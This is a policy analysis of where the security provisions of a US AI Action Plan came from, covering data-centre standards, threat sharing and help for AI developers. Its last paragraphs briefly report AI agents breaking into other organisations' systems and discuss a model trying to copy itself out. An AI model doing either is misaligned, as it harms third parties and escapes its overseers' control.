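IFP thought Biden's security conditions were too weak. Its paper *Special Compute Zones* proposed regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters using at least five gigawatts, about as much power as several large nuclear plants produce. The government would speed up permits and help finance power stations, on federal land or elsewhere. In return, companies would commit to protecting their technology.

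IFP justified this by arguing that each AI company has reason to spend less on security than the country needs. The companies are racing each other, and one that spent enough to keep out China's best hackers would risk falling behind. If a foreign government stole a powerful model and used it against the United States, the public would bear much of the harm. Faster access to energy, which every developer wants, would make the extra spending worthwhile.

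The proposal was public before Ball joined OSTP. Frazier, Fist and colleagues (2025) discussed the series it belongs to on a Lawfare podcast on 4 March. Eleven days later IFP (2025) repeated the main points in its comment on the plan. IFP wanted the government to require the most advanced sites to meet several existing federal security standards. Because these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, it also wanted agencies to help directly with screening staff, testing defences and designing secure buildings. IFP found similar proposals in other public comments, which would link security to subsidised energy or export licences.

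Ball knew the argument. He disliked such leases but told Statecraft, whose interviewer also works with IFP, that he was "more okay with" IFP's version than with other plans for federal land. He worried that the government could write whatever it liked into a lease, and Biden's order gives that worry some support. Security was one of the order's sixteen criteria for choosing companies, alongside union agreements and energy efficiency, and the leases would also have required enough new clean power to match a data centre's electricity use hour by hour.

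The plan includes both parts of IFP's bargain but does not make one conditional on the other, so developers can take the federal land and refuse the help with security. If IFP was right about the incentives, this is a serious weakness, because companies that spend more on security than their rivals would still fall behind. Government help could lower the cost of good security, but it would not remove the competitive disadvantage of being slower and more careful.

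The government soon brought back a mild version of the condition. On 8 September 2025, less than seven weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centres at its Idaho National Laboratory. According to an editor's note in Statecraft, each proposal had to include a security plan. The department would probably want one from any tenant at a nuclear research site, so this does not show that IFP had changed anyone's mind.

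### Who first proposed the data-centre standard

| Date | Source | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | RAND | Five security levels that AI companies could use |
| 14 January 2025 | Executive Order 14141 | NIST and AISI identify standards for private frontier data centres on federal land |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic's comment | NIST standards for the clusters that train and run AI |
| 15 March 2025 | IFP's comment | A pilot highly secure data centre |
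| 23 July 2025 | The plan | New standards for military and intelligence data centres |

Biden's order is the earliest of these to give federal agencies the job of setting security standards for AI data centres, so the general idea did not start with Anthropic or IFP. The order divides the work much as the plan does. Both involve NIST, its AI institute, the Defense Department and intelligence officials, but the plan drops the Energy Department and adds the National Security Council.

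IFP is a more likely source of the emphasis on a separate class of unusually secure data centres. Its comment recommended a pilot data centre of this kind and argued that such security "must be treated as a national priority". The comment also mentioned the use of AI in defence and intelligence, which is the plan's reason for the standards. IFP complained that existing standards were incomplete, which is consistent with the White House's request for new ones.

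These similarities don't prove that Ball used the comment. IFP recommended a building, whereas the plan recommends standards. Anyone who had read Biden's order and considered the military's needs could have reached the same recommendation independently. IAPS had also publicly advised OSTP, in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, on building trust in American AI and denying advantages to adversaries. After the release, IAPS praised the plan's attention to secure defence systems, but this is weak evidence that IAPS proposed the standards.

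No outside proposal in the table accounts for the restriction to government contractors. Biden, Anthropic and IFP all wanted protection for the places where companies train frontier models. Ball or the agencies may have chosen the narrower scope because the government can set terms for its own contractors without regulating anyone else.

The plan also lists federally funded research and development centres (independent bodies that do long-term work for agencies) among the groups that might help write the standards. RAND runs several of these centres. Agencies routinely consult them, so the mention is weak evidence that RAND influenced the plan, but it gave RAND a possible way to influence the standards later.

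### Warnings and incident response

The items on sharing threats and responding to incidents came largely from work agencies were already doing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) released a playbook on AI the same day Biden signed his infrastructure order. The playbook explained how companies could voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what legal protection they would have, and what the agency would do with the information.

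Five of the plan's twelve security items explicitly build on existing documents or arrangements. These items refer to the military's AI toolkits, an intelligence directive on AI, CISA's incident playbooks, established channels for sharing vulnerabilities, and a cybersecurity order that Trump signed on 6 June 2025. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported on the day of the plan's release that it continued earlier efforts on secure design.

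Some of the vocabulary also supports this. One incident-response item mentions "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that a cyber team takes to the site of an attack. The phrase probably came from someone who had worked with such teams, perhaps when agencies reviewed the draft, rather than from a safety researcher. Like any agency's wording, it is better evidence of who edited the item than of who first wanted it included.

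The AI-ISAC is the least routine of these items because it would be a new body. IAPS later linked it to its own research on information sharing, which had called for a "nervous system" inside government for AI threats. But ISACs are a common answer to cybersecurity problems, so an official could easily have proposed one for AI independently. IAPS's work is better evidence that the idea had expert support than that the White House got it from IAPS.

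### Protection from theft had many supporters

The table applies the four kinds of evidence to the main security items.

| Item | Distinctive detail | Earlier official source | Timing | Supporters with other motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for developers | None | Biden's 2024 memorandum | Companies and safety groups asked before the first draft | AI companies, intelligence agencies, officials worried about China |
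| Data-centre standards | Partial matches with Executive Order 14141 and IFP | Executive Order 14141 | Both came before the first draft | Defense and intelligence agencies |
| Threat sharing | A separate centre for AI | CISA's playbook | Playbook came before the RFI | CISA, operators of critical infrastructure |
| Secure design | Names of existing government documents | Those documents | Work already under way | The agencies responsible for them |
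| Incident response | "Fly-away kits" | CISA's existing playbooks | Work already under way | CISA, cybersecurity companies |

The provision on helping developers would very probably have appeared without any one of its several sources, and it is the clearest such case in the plan. Biden's 2024 memorandum had already made it government policy to help AI companies resist foreign spies. Anthropic, Google, ARI and METR had asked for cooperation on security. Vice President Vance had promised in Paris to protect American AI from theft.

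Companies had cared about protecting model weights for years. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported on their precautions when RAND's work was new. OpenAI said it let outsiders use its best models only through an online service, so that it kept control of the weights. Developers and officials already agreed with any safety group that argued for protecting weights in 2025.

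More advocacy of the same kind would not have made the item much stronger either. Everyone could agree that the government should offer help, since the offer placed no burden on companies. The disagreement was over whether companies should have to accept it. ARI had wanted firms that refused simulated attacks to lose sensitive contracts, and IFP had wanted security commitments in return for federal assistance, but the plan includes neither condition.

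Safety researchers may have had more effect on what counts as good security. RAND later extended its security levels to cover the techniques behind AI models, which are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Agencies offering help under the plan would need some such guide to decide what a company should do first, and the researchers' influence would appear in that advice rather than in the plan's bullet.

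It is less certain that the data-centre standard would have appeared without outside help. Ball said the plan was vague in places because some questions needed more discussion than three months allowed, and he described a high-security data centre as politically and technically difficult. An official short of time might have left the standard out if nobody had argued for it. But the military needed secure computing itself, and Biden's order had already given NIST a related task, so outside advocates were probably not essential.

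### What happened to the threat-sharing centre

In February 2026, more than six months after the plan came out, the government was still discussing the AI-ISAC. Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he said the administration wanted to get its relationship with industry right. According to ExecutiveGov, the National Cyber Director's office was separately writing a policy framework for AI security.

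Legal uncertainty made sharing information about cyber threats less attractive to companies. A 2015 law protects those that share, but Congress had been renewing it for only a few months at a time. On 1 February, FDD (2026), a national security think tank, urged a long-term renewal. Homeland Security also designed a new council where officials and companies could discuss threats to critical infrastructure. Its charter left out the liability protections that members of the previous council had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A company that has just lost a model to hackers has little reason to tell its competitors if they or a regulator could use the admission against it.

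In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a different body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, with willing companies. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute repairs. The order does not mention the AI-ISAC.

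Most of the plan's security items were mainly meant to protect AI systems and the places that house them, whereas the clearinghouse deals with flaws in software generally, which AI had become very good at finding. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) compared the clearinghouse to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which selected companies reportedly used the Claude Mythos model to find thousands of vulnerabilities. The order also continues the plan's concern that operators of critical infrastructure often have little money for defence. It directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, in some cases including the most capable AI models, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain.

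### Help for developers after the plan

More came of the recommendation on hackers and insiders. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 instructed agencies to act on it, but did not include CAISI, which the plan had named as one of the leaders of this work. Executive Order 14409 made protecting American intellectual property from theft part of its stated policy, and required safeguards against leaks when developers show the government their unreleased models.

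Progress on the data-centre standards is harder for outsiders to judge, because agencies can set requirements for classified facilities without publishing them. Ball suggested giving the project a deadline that officials could not ignore, such as a visit by the president or the defence secretary to a finished building.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Most of the plan's security items assume instead that an attacker breaks into an AI system. Its incident-response items were still broad enough to be useful, and NIST linked them to its later practices for agents that act without instruction.

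Stronger protection of model weights would have done less. RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it, and these could also hinder a model that tried to copy itself. But they would not stop an agent from attacking someone else's computers over an internet connection its developer had left open.
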